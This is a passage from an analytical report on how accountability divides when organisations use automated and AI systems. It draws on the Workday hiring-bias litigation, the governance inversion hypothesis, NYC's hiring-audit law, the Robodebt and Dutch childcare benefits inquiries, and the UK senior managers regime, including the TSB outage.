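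- In June 2026 she ruled that Workday must also face nationwide claims under California law. Miller (2026), in *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools*, quotes her reasoning that the applicants had sufficiently alleged that Workday took part in the misconduct from its California headquarters.
- In July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately against the ruling on disparate impact, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* case page.

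These rulings decide which claims can go forward, not whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. The theory rests on employment law, so it wouldn't automatically apply to a company that supplies credit scores.

The group claim could still get around the many hands problem. Judge Lin said that the applicants could use common evidence to show whether the system disadvantages people over 40, however much weight each employer gives its recommendations. The applicants therefore don't have to first work out how hundreds of employers made their decisions. Market concentration gives large suppliers a lot of power over their customers, but it also makes it practical to sue one supplier on behalf of many people.

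Suppliers might respond by giving their software less power to decide, or just by calling it advice and requiring the customer's staff to approve every result. The second response could reduce the supplier's legal risk without improving any decisions. It would also create more jobs like that of the lender's case reviewer.

The law can make several companies pay for a harm even when nobody can trace its exact cause. The review on Jotwell mentions joint and several liability, which lets a victim recover the whole loss from any one of the liable parties. That company then has to recover the others' shares from them. The lender's customer would therefore not have to trace the chain herself. But if the lender paid the full 2 million and then claimed against the model provider, the cap in the contract might limit what it got back to 300,000.

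## How governance procedures can grow while control shrinks

If the lender operates in the EU, the AI Act will require it to write documents, keep logs and sign agreements with its suppliers. It will probably set up another committee to manage this work. The lender will then have more policies, meetings and records, but its executive committee may be no better at finding and stopping a bad instruction, and could even become worse at it.

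### Procedures that daily work goes around

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained why organisations keep procedures that have little effect on their work. Regulators, investors and the public expect organisations to have certain structures, so organisations adopt them to look legitimate, whether or not they help. Where the official structure would interfere with the work, the organisation lets daily practice differ from it. This lasting separation is called decoupling.

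Suppose the lender adopts a rule that compliance must approve every change to the AI agent's instructions. Approval takes two weeks, and the product team has a growth target. The team starts calling most of its rewrites "tuning", which the rule doesn't mention, and submits a form only when a change seems important. Compliance builds up a file of approved forms, but the file doesn't include the instruction that cut limits for self-employed customers. That instruction gave more weight to regular monthly pay, which looked like tuning to the team.

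This can happen without anyone being dishonest. Decoupling can even help an organisation satisfy outsiders with conflicting demands and still get its work done. If compliance would have approved the instruction anyway, the lender lost nothing by skipping the form, and the damage comes from the committee's belief that the file is complete.

### Audits that check the procedure

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power described how auditors often can't inspect the work itself, so they inspect the organisation's system for controlling it. An organisation can then pass an audit with good procedures and records, whatever its results, and it has a reason to arrange its work to be easy to audit.

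The lender's internal auditors might ask whether the agent has an approval file, whether a person signed off on every large increase and whether the committee received its quarterly summaries. All three answers would be yes, but the auditors would not learn from them that limits for the self-employed had fallen by a third, or that the case reviewer has three minutes per case.

Auditors have decent reasons to work this way. They can't recheck every change to a credit limit, and a small sample wouldn't help much. If 4% of customers are self-employed, a random sample of 60 customers' limits would include two or three of theirs, too few to show a pattern.

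The two problems need different checks. An auditor who compared the agent's past instructions with the forms in compliance's file would soon discover the decoupling. In Power's case, staff follow the procedure and the records are accurate, so further checks of the procedure will find nothing wrong, and someone has to examine the limits instead.

In the essay *Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility*, Heilbrunn (2026) applies a similar idea to AI. He argues that organisations are replacing accountability with auditability, the ability to reconstruct a decision and verify that staff followed the procedure. His example is a bank where a credit officer acts on a score that neither she nor her branch manager can explain. The data scientists understand the model's design but not every prediction, and the executives who approved the model don't understand how it works. Each of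 them can document their own part, but nobody can answer for the whole decision.

The first half of that claim is plausible. Heilbrunn supports the second half with philosophy and invented examples, in a paper that has not been peer reviewed and measures neither quantity. Records can also make accountability possible, as OpenAI's logs did after the Medicare breach. But good records harm accountability when a forum accepts them in place of an answer.

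### The Governance Inversion Hypothesis

Decoupling means that procedures fail to add control. A paper from June 2026 makes the stronger claim that they can take control away. Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, separates two things that people tend to treat as one:

- Governance formalisation is the visible part, such as committees, policies, ethics frameworks and compliance systems.
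- Governance control is the organisation's actual ability to direct how its AI systems behave, when they go live, how they change and what they decide.

The hypothesis is that regulatory pressure on organisations that rely heavily on AI may increase governance procedures while weakening control. Frimpong proposes four mechanisms and attaches a testable proposition to each. The last column of the table below applies the mechanisms to the lender.

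| Mechanism | Proposition | Signs to look for | At the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragmented authority | Pressure adds governance structures but makes authority over AI less concentrated | Overlapping committees, unclear vetoes | Legal, compliance, data governance and an ethics committee all review the agent, and each assumes another can stop it |
| Symbolic structures | Pressure adds visible structures without a proportionate gain in control | Advisory roles, principles that nobody enforces | The ethics committee publishes principles but can't block an instruction |
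| Control passing to outsiders | Reliance on external AI separates accountability from control | Little access to models, limited audit rights | The lender rents a monitoring tool to meet the new rules and can't inspect it either |
| Paralysis | Layers of procedure make intervention slower and less coherent | Slow escalation, many approvals | Four offices must agree to suspend the agent, and the next monthly revision goes out before the last one replies |

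The fifth proposition is that inversion is more likely when formal governance grows but authority doesn't become more concentrated along with it. The sixth is that inversion is stronger when the AI is complex, the organisation depends heavily on suppliers, and its internal governance is already weak.

Frimpong also distinguishes inversion from Power's later work on risk management. Power was concerned with what an organisation knows, since it can add categories of risk without reducing its uncertainty. Inversion concerns who can act, and a bank might understand a fault perfectly but be unable to stop it because the authority to do so is spread over too many offices.

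The paper is conceptual and doesn't test its propositions. Frimpong calls them exploratory, says that inversion doesn't happen everywhere, and doesn't argue against regulation. He cites his earlier study with O. K. Botchey, which found that many AI governance roles are advisory and poorly resourced. That finding is consistent with the hypothesis, but also with those organisations having had even less control before they created the roles.

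Several of the propositions are also weaker than the headline claim. Only the first and fourth are about procedure removing control. The second allows control to rise, as long as it rises less than the number of structures, so it describes something close to ordinary decoupling. The third concerns buying AI from outsiders, which companies would do even without regulation. The fifth is nearly circular, because low concentration of authority is both the condition supposed to produce inversion and one of its suggested signs.

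The first also has the problem that authority can be concentrated outside the governing body, as it was in the lender's product team. Giving compliance a veto over the agent's instructions would have fragmented that authority, and might well have preserved the self-employed customers' limits. Fragmentation does the most harm in an emergency, when somebody has to act and several people can block the action. For changes that can wait, the purpose of a control is often to give a second office a veto. The paralysis mechanism therefore seems the most promising of the four, and is also the easiest to measure.

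### Two other explanations, and how to test them

If regulated organisations turn out to have more procedure and less control, rapid adoption of AI may have caused both, rather than regulation. A bank that goes from three AI systems to three hundred will write more policies and find it harder to keep track of what the systems do. It might have lost even more control without the policies.

Rules may also strengthen a weak central office. The lender's compliance staff can stop a launch, but after the launch they can only try to persuade the product team. A legal duty to suspend a risky system would give them an argument the team can't ignore. A rule requiring evidence before approval would also make it easier for a busy committee to withhold approval until the team supplies that evidence.

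A test would need to measure procedure and control separately, before and after a rule takes effect, at organisations that the rule covers and similar ones that it doesn't. Procedure is easy to count. For control, researchers could run drills in which they ask an organisation to stop a faulty agent and time the response, or plant mistakes and see how many reach someone who can correct them. Here are invented results for two groups of lenders:

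| Average | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval steps, covered lenders | 4 | 9 | +5 |
| Approval steps, other lenders | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| Hours to stop a faulty agent, covered lenders | 6 | 10 | +4 |
| Hours to stop a faulty agent, other lenders | 6 | 11 | +5 |

The rule seems to have saved the covered lenders an hour, because their responses slowed by an hour less than those of the other lenders. Data from the covered lenders alone would match Frimpong's prediction, since they had more steps and responded more slowly. If the other lenders had slowed by only one hour, the rule would have added three hours, and the hypothesis would have some support.

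Testing the sixth proposition would help to distinguish inversion from the idea that rules strengthen weak offices. Frimpong expects organisations with weak internal governance before the rule to lose the most control. If rules give authority to offices that had none, those organisations should gain the most. The AI Act's duties for credit assessment don't apply until December 2027, so there is still time to collect baseline data.

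### New York City's law on hiring tools

One AI rule has already been in force long enough for researchers to study what organisations did about it. New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began to enforce it in July 2023. It covers software that substantially helps employers to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, sets out the main duties in DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023):

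- An independent auditor must check the tool for bias within the year before its use.
- The employer must publish a summary of the results.
- The employer must tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least 10 business days before using it.

The audit has to compare how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. As a rule of thumb, American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign that a selection method may be discriminatory.

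However, Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to act on a low ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and still comply fully with the law. DCWP points out that other laws prohibit discrimination, but a different city agency handles those complaints.

Very few employers published audit reports or notices to candidates. For Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so other parts of the job market may differ.

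Nobody can tell whether the roughly 95% of employers with missing audits broke the law. The law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the tool's score 40% of the weight, and an interview and past experience 30% each, needs an audit, but another employer using the same tool doesn't if it gives each a third. Outsiders can't see the weights, and each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that a missing audit doesn't prove a violation. Of 26 firms that answered their questions, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them.

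Employers also have a reason not to publish audit results, because a published ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit. By comparison, the fine for one continuing violation can't exceed $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then chosen not to publish it.

One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City to comply with the law, though it still used them elsewhere. They think the law is most likely to work this way, by making employers consider what their tools do and whether they need them. This is a single self-reported case, and nobody knows whether candidates were better off with the alternative, but it suggests that the law is not purely ceremonial.

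### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. Of these audits, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. In the smaller sample that Wright and colleagues examined, only nine of 386 individual ratios were that low. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because one audit contains many ratios. If each ratio independently had a 3% chance of being that low, an audit with 20 ratios would have a 46% chance of including at least one.

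The more serious problem is that some of the audits reveal little about the tools. The rules let auditors use test data when there isn't enough real data, and DCWP set no requirements for that test data. Gerchick and colleagues found audits that had generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results measured that function rather than the tool. Only 16% of reports used test data, but the audits with random scores are a very clear example of Power's argument.

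Audits based on real applicants have gaps too, and 83% of all the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, and the sex of another 20 applicants is unknown. If all 20 were women the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 45/120, and the ratio would fall to 0.75. If all 20 were women it selected, the ratio would be 1.08. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation wherever an audit disclosed the number of applicants with missing data, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

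Employers may also combine their data with that of other companies using the same tool, even for different kinds of job. Suppose the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for warehouse jobs, and the reverse for office jobs. In each kind of job, one sex is selected at only 60% of the other's rate. Across both, the tool selects 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women, a ratio of 1. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for ignoring how combined figures can differ from those for each position. The lender's average credit limit hid a similar problem.

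Auditors are responsible for some of this, but the rules permit most of it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

The audits may still be very useful to the companies that publish them. One vendor claimed that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias, although the public version apparently didn't give the number of applicants in each group. Another audit used only test data and marked every result green. These audits fit Meyer and Rowan's argument that organisations adopt formal procedures to gain legitimacy, whether or not the procedures make their work more effective.

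### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. It called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP mostly waited for complaints, so the Comptroller's auditors called the city's helpline and tried to make some. Three-quarters of the calls never reached DCWP. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law, as reported by Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Their firm, DCI, sells bias audits, so stricter enforcement would be good for its business.)

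DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, though these were not proven violations. All 32 companies had already published audits, so the review couldn't have caught an employer that published nothing.

DCWP, the agency responsible for enforcing the procedure, had an official workbook for such investigations and could have asked the city's technology office for help. According to the Comptroller, DCWP neither followed its own workbook nor consulted that office when it assessed possible violations.

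DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has reported. That refusal is hard to reconcile with its claim about non-compliance, because an agency that receives few complaints, and knows that most test complaints went astray, has little basis for judging how common violations are. It is also unclear whether DCWP may investigate proactively. Wright and colleagues say that the law gives it no power to do so, while the Comptroller's auditors concluded that it may.

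The city also relies on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use, a practice the Comptroller has criticised (City & State, 2026). In reply, a spokesman pointed to the record number of tools in the city's latest annual report. That increase could mean that agencies are reporting more fully or that they are using more AI.

The Comptroller's review was also a formal audit, but it avoided the weakness that Power described. Its auditors tested the city's complaints line by calling it, whereas a check that the line existed would have found no problem. DCWP then agreed to change how it works. Auditors will need to call again to find out whether it has done so.

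Local Law 144 is therefore good evidence that an AI rule can produce documents without much control, but it only weakly supports inversion, because nobody measured how well employers controlled their hiring tools before the law, and null compliance makes that hard to measure now. The law applies only to jobs linked to the city, and many employers use the same software across the country, so researchers with access to those employers' records could compare how often each one changed, restricted or dropped a tool in New York and elsewhere. If employers intervened less in New York after 2023 while their practice elsewhere stayed the same, that would be the first real support for Frimpong's claim.

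## What the Robodebt and Dutch childcare benefits inquiries found

Researchers had to judge New York's law on hiring tools from outside because nobody could make employers explain how they used the tools. Public inquiries can demand internal emails and question officials under oath. The inquiries into Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal provide unusually detailed evidence of how accountability divides inside large organisations.

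Robodebt was automation based on rules that people wrote, and the same figures always produced the same result. The Dutch tax authority also used a risk model that learned from past cases, although an ordinary legal rule caused much of the harm. Neither case involved AI agents. Both led to inquiries because they went badly wrong, so they can't show how often such systems cause harm.

### How Robodebt calculated debts

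Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight. Under Robodebt, which ran from 2015, the Department of Human Services (DHS) compared the income recipients had reported with the annual figures their employers had given the tax office. If the two didn't match and the recipient couldn't explain why, the system used income averaging, which spread the employer's figure evenly over the period of employment, often a whole year.

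Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, A$26,000 in total, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other half. She correctly reports no income for those 13 fortnights. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in each, including those on benefit. If her benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100 (a simplified rule), the system would reclaim A$450 per fortnight, or A$5,850. A 10% penalty would bring the debt to A$6,435, although she owes nothing. The error doesn't cancel out over the year, because she received no benefit in the months when averaging understated her income.

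Students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide, according to an Austaxpolicy article by an expert who wrote a report for the Royal Commission.

DHS had seldom used averaging before, and when it did, the recipient had usually agreed that it reflected their earnings. Compliance officers had reviewed about 20,000 files a year and asked employers for details. The new plan covered 866,857 potential overpayments from three financial years, with as little staff involvement as possible. These figures come from the overview of the Royal Commission's findings in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

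In 2014, DHS's own analysis found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amount staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). The errors were predictable, so this was not a responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described.

### Where the warnings stopped

DHS paid the benefits, but a separate Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for the policy and the law. The idea for Robodebt came from DHS's compliance branch, which was under pressure to find savings. Two officials there, neither of them a lawyer, misread a section of the Social Security Act as general permission to average income. They used one formula to settle questions that compliance officers had previously investigated file by file. This is an example of discretion moving to the people who design a system.

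DSS's lawyers saw the problem before the scheme began. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, received a briefing that the plan would need a change in the law. On 20 February he agreed that the two departments should develop the plan. By 3 March, the version for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging. It stated that no legislation was needed and, falsely, that DHS would assess income as before. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March.

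The Royal Commission traced many later warnings too, and most of them ended with a particular person or office:

| When | Warning | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | DSS lawyers advised that averaging might not comply with the law | DHS officials removed averaging from the Cabinet proposal |
| 2015 | About 60% of people in a pilot didn't respond, so DHS would often have only an average to go on | Mark Withnell, a DHS general manager, advised that the briefing would not go to the department's head |
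| 2016–17 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, reported that staff couldn't investigate debts properly | Her managers, and then Kathryn Campbell, the head of DHS, who didn't engage with her concerns |
| January 2017 | DHS's acting head asked for legal advice on averaging | Campbell told staff to stop preparing it |
| Early 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman asked DSS for its legal advice | DSS first withheld the 2014 advice, then sent it with a false explanation |
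| March 2017 | A tribunal ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt | DHS neither appealed nor changed its method |
| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz advised DSS that averaging was unlawful | DSS left the advice in draft for more than a year |

The Ombudsman's April 2017 report on Robodebt relied heavily on a letter in which Finn Pratt, the head of DSS, stated that the scheme met legislative requirements. Pratt's staff had drafted the letter, and he didn't know about the 2014 advice. Ministers then cited the Ombudsman's report as proof that Robodebt was lawful. The scheme seemed to have the support of a department head and an independent watchdog, but both had depended on what the same few officials chose to tell them.

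Two court cases forced the government to address the issue in 2019. On 24 September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaged tax data couldn't establish a debt without further evidence. The minister, Stuart Robert, learned of this opinion on 29 October. He couldn't easily dismiss it, and ten days later, on 8 November, he ordered an end to the practice. However, the Royal Commission found that officials had told him in July about earlier government legal advice supporting the same conclusion.

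### Who paid and who answered

The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. The New Daily (2023) puts the 2020 settlement of the victims' class action at A$1.2 billion, but most of that was refunds and cancelled debts, and only A$112 million was compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, after the victims' lawyers challenged the first settlement using evidence the Royal Commission uncovered.

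Compensation could not repair all of the harm. Felicity de Somerville told Michael West Media that the scheme took A$11,500 from her bank account without warning in 2017 (*‘Grossly disappointing’: robodebt victim’s despair*, 2026). The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after DHS pursued them for debts, and was confident that there had been other such deaths.

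In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former public servants had breached their code of conduct 97 times between them. The Royal Commission had referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which published its findings in March 2026. According to *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026), two of the six engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell intentionally misled DSS officers while they were preparing the Cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson, a deputy head of DSS, intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

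The other four, including Morrison and Campbell, were cleared of corruption. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's full report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), explains why the Commission didn't refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution. Prosecutors couldn't use some of the pair's key admissions in a criminal trial, and the remaining evidence was too weak to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. The investigations that the Royal Commission recommended are now complete, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*.

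The two commissions disagree about Morrison. The Royal Commission found that he allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask an obvious question. He had signed a briefing that called for new legislation, and weeks later he put forward a proposal stating that none was needed.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission rejects this criticism. Robodebt was one of 51 proposals in a single budget submission, and the Cabinet committee met for four to six hours at a time over six to eight weeks. Ministers worked mainly from summaries, rarely consulted the full proposals, and relied on the department heads who had certified them. Even if Morrison had asked about the missing legislation, he would probably have heard that DSS now understood the scheme better and was satisfied that it was lawful.

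That last argument helps Morrison but is worrying for anyone who relies on central control. A minister who asks the right question and gets a false answer is no better informed than one who never asks. Like Aghion and Tirole's overloaded principal, the committee approved what it hadn't checked, but it was relying on a certificate prepared by people who had either concealed the problem or failed to check for it. The Royal Commission still has a point, because Morrison had seen a warning that most of the committee had not.

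### What a better-informed government would have done

One way to separate the harm caused by divided accountability from the harm caused by policy is to ask what harm would still have occurred if all officials had known everything that any one of them knew.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission thinks that if Cabinet had received competent independent legal advice in 2015, it would very likely not have approved the scheme without new legislation, if at all. It blames the compliance branch's "profound ignorance of social security law and legislation" and its failure to involve DHS's own lawyers properly. The scheme's designers worked in a different department from the people who understood the law, and the Royal Commission found that DHS had been reluctant to share information about the plan with DSS.

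But the split between the departments doesn't fully explain even this stage, because Withnell chose to deceive DSS officers. He knew that the scheme would use averaging and told them that it wouldn't. The split gave him the opportunity, and the pressure for savings gave him a reason.

Ignorance is a much weaker explanation from early 2017, when newspapers were reporting on many people with demonstrably wrong debts and ministers knew that the scheme averaged incomes. The Royal Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme then. Instead, Alan Tudge, the human services minister, defended it. He also used benefit recipients' information in the media to discourage criticism, which the Royal Commission called an abuse of power.

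Tudge made some improvements, including a manual step before the system could calculate a debt from an average. But about 52% to 66% of debt calculations still used averaging in the three financial years from mid-2017. The extra human involvement couldn't fix the main problem, because the unlawful method remained in place.

Other harm was part of the plan from the start. The government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years from the wider budget package, mostly through Robodebt. To achieve these savings, DHS made recipients prove what they had earned up to five years earlier, even though its website had advised them to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Clearer lines of accountability would have made it easier to identify who chose these methods, without making them less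 harsh.

Some later ministers lacked important information. Officials told Michael Keenan, who took over human services in December 2017, that the scheme's legal basis was "sound". Divided accountability therefore continued to cause harm after 2017. But by then ministers knew enough to demand proper legal advice, and they could have suspended the scheme while they waited for it.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. Several, such as attaching legal advice to proposals, would prevent a repeat of the 2015 Cabinet decision. The prime minister's department told the anti-corruption investigators in February 2026 that the government had implemented most of the changes to Cabinet proposals. These changes would help a government that wants to stay within the law, but they can't prevent it from legislating for a harsh policy.

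### How small errors ruined Dutch families

A benefits office within the Dutch tax authority pays parents childcare benefit in advance and later settles any overpayment or underpayment. For years, the office reclaimed a family's entire annual benefit if the parents couldn't prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs.

Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year, of which the benefit covers €10,000. The parents should pay the other €2,000 but can prove only €1,800 of their payments. A proportionate rule would recognise €11,800 of costs and reduce the benefit to about €9,833, so they would repay about €167. Under the all-or-nothing rule, they would owe the full €10,000, about 60 times as much. Families who had claimed for several years could owe tens of thousands of euros, and the tax authority refused many of them an ordinary repayment plan because it regarded them as fraudulent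 or grossly negligent.

The office used a risk classification model to help decide whom to check. The model learned from earlier applications that staff had judged correct or incorrect, and gave new applications a risk score. Staff then examined those with the highest scores. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and that using it was unlawful and discriminatory. It fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for this and other misuse of nationality data, and another €3.7 million in 2022 over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The tax authority paid both fines from public money, so the officials involved did not pay any of it themselves.

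Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the staff who checked high-scoring applications didn't know why the model had flagged them, so they had no specific suspicion to test. A reviewer in that position may keep looking until she finds a mistake, and under the all-or-nothing rule, a small mistake was enough for a family to lose the whole benefit.

The model affected which families were scrutinized, and the repayment rule determined how much they lost. Even a fair model would have exposed families of every nationality to the same ruinous demands. The tax authority also came to suspect many families without using the model. In 2014, for example, it stopped the benefits of about 300 families because it suspected the childminding agency they used.

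### What each branch of the Dutch state contributed

In *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), a Dutch parliamentary committee concluded that the government, parliament and the courts had all violated basic principles of the rule of law.

Parliament had passed strict legislation that made little allowance for hardship. In 2013, after news that gangs had brought people from Bulgaria to claim Dutch benefits, its members demanded tougher action against fraud. The government set up a ministerial committee on fraud under Prime Minister Mark Rutte and expected the tax authority's additional fraud work to pay for itself. This gave the authority a financial reason to find overpayments, much as the savings target did at DHS.

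In 2017, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised that it had treated the childminding agency's families wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors didn't follow the advice, and the public learned of it only in 2020. Responsibility was also split between the finance ministry, which oversaw the tax authority, and the social affairs ministry, which was responsible for childcare policy. Both had received signs that the rules were too harsh, but neither changed them in time.

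The Council of State, the highest court for benefit disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, when it ruled that the law had left room for proportionate repayments. In a 2021 review of its own conduct, it acknowledged that it had kept to the strict interpretation for too long.

The many hands problem extended across the whole state, as each institution could use another's position to justify its own. The court treated strict recovery as what the legislators had wanted, and officials could cite the court's judgments as proof that they had no choice. The court was an external check, but it ended up protecting the practice, as the Ombudsman's report did with Robodebt.

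Rutte's cabinet resigned in January 2021, but he went on to lead the next government. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal case against the tax authority. The government promised each recognised victim at least €30,000. A second parliamentary inquiry, *Blind to People and the Law* (2024), again found failures in all three branches of the state and warned that something similar could happen.

The families from the childminding agency might have received compensation years earlier if the Dutch government had shared what it knew internally. But officials applied the full repayment rule openly, ministries heard that it was too harsh, and judges upheld it in public rulings. Most of the harm from full repayment therefore came from a policy that the people in charge either supported or tolerated.

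The Dutch policy was less clearly a single decision than Robodebt, though. Ministers and parliament deliberately chose to be tough on fraud, but it is harder to find when anyone decided that a missing €200 should cost a family €10,000. That result depended on how officials read the law and on judges who accepted their reading. Divided accountability helped create the policy and then made it difficult to correct.

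### Which mechanisms the evidence supports

The table compares both cases with the mechanisms from earlier sections. It also includes deliberate central policy, because a well-informed government with full control could have caused much of the same harm. "Suggests" means the evidence fits the mechanism but leaves an important part of it unproven. The Dutch column also draws on the regulator and Amnesty International.

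| Mechanism | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility divides among many contributors | Shows: one department had the legal knowledge and another designed the scheme | Shows: two ministries, parliament and the courts all contributed |
| Real authority moves away from the formal decision-maker | Shows for 2015, when officials hid averaging from Cabinet; much weaker from 2017 | Suggests: the benefits office shaped the rule in practice, but ministers could have changed it |
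| Discretion moves to system designers | Shows: one formula replaced individual investigations | Suggests: the model influenced whom staff checked, but people applied the repayment rule |
| Review can't keep up with volume | Suggests: ministers relied on summaries of 51 proposals, but a false certificate also misled them | Suggests: staff checked only the highest-scoring applications |
| Human sign-off adds little | Shows: averaging continued after Tudge added a manual step | Suggests: reviewers didn't know why the model had flagged an application |
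| The centre can't see what is happening | Shows for the legal advice, though officials concealed some of it; does not show for the wrong debts after January 2017 | Shows for Palmen's advice; does not show for the repayment rule |
| Responsibility passes to outside suppliers | Does not show: DHS designed the scheme itself | Does not show: the harm came from the state's own rule and decisions |
| Official procedures become decoupled from practice | Shows: the Cabinet proposal ruled out a change that DHS then made | Does not show: officials applied the harsh rule openly |
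| A machine causes harm that nobody could foresee | Does not show: DHS knew in 2014 that averaging was inaccurate | Does not show: people chose nationality as an input and enforced full repayment |
| Deliberate central policy causes the harm | Shows: ministers sought savings and kept the scheme after its errors became public | Shows: the government and parliament demanded strict enforcement, though nobody clearly chose its worst effects |

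## Making one named person answerable

It took a royal commission and an anti-corruption investigation to establish which officials knew what about Robodebt. An organisation can avoid some of that work by deciding in advance who will answer for a system. It can name an owner for each AI system on its register, or appoint a chief AI officer to answer for all of them, as the White House told US federal agencies to do in 2024. The law can also make senior executives personally liable to a penalty if they neglect their part of the business.

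Each version has a weakness. The owner of a single system may know it well but be too junior to overrule anyone. A chief AI officer is more senior but has less time for each system. If she spent half an hour a month on each of the lender's estimated 300 systems, she would need 150 hours a month, nearly all her working time.

Naming one person might still work. In the example of Holmström's model, none of the five teams would pay 30 for a check because they all shared the loss. A named owner would run the check if she expected to lose more than 30 by skipping it, but an expected loss of 10 would be too small to persuade her. No penalty would help if she had no power to order the check.

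### How the UK regime works

The UK introduced a personal legal duty for senior bankers in March 2016, under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR), and later extended it to most financial firms. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, enforces it to keep banks and insurers sound, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) does so to protect customers and markets.

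Every senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, a document for the regulators listing the parts of the business she answers for. Larger firms also keep a map of how these responsibilities fit together. After a failure, the regulators can look up who was in charge of the area.

The named person isn't liable just because she is in charge. Doyle Clayton's *PRA fines the former Chief Information Officer of TSB Bank* (2023) describes her main duty as taking reasonable steps to ensure that her part of the business complies with regulatory requirements. The regulator has to show that she did less than someone in her position could reasonably have done. Thompson similarly excuses ignorance only if it wasn't negligent.

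### What "reasonable steps" meant at TSB

In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers from a computer system run by Lloyds, its former owner, to a new one. Online, mobile and telephone banking failed, as did technology in the branches. The problems affected 1.9 million customers and took until December to resolve.

SABIS, an IT company owned by TSB's Spanish parent, had built the new system with the help of 85 other suppliers, none of which had a contract with TSB. Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, was responsible for the relationship with SABIS, whose Spanish arm he had previously run. The PRA fined him and gave its reasons in its *Final Notice* (2023).

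TSB had plenty of formal governance, including three lines of defence, a grid of assurance questions with evidence for each answer, and outside consultants who produced more than 40 reports. The board received a 972-page memo recommending the move, in which every executive attested that their own area was ready. The attestations were identical, except that Abarca's had an extra paragraph in which he said that SABIS had confirmed its readiness and that he was satisfied the confirmation could be relied upon.

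The confirmation was a letter SABIS had sent him 12 days earlier, and the board papers didn't include it. The PRA found that he had relied on it too heavily:

| What Abarca relied on | Why the PRA found it insufficient |
|---|---|
| The letter from SABIS | Parts of it described what SABIS expected to happen, and some tests were unfinished; he never asked for an updated letter |
| Assurances that the most critical suppliers had given SABIS | Most had caveats, and he didn't verify whether SABIS had examined them critically |
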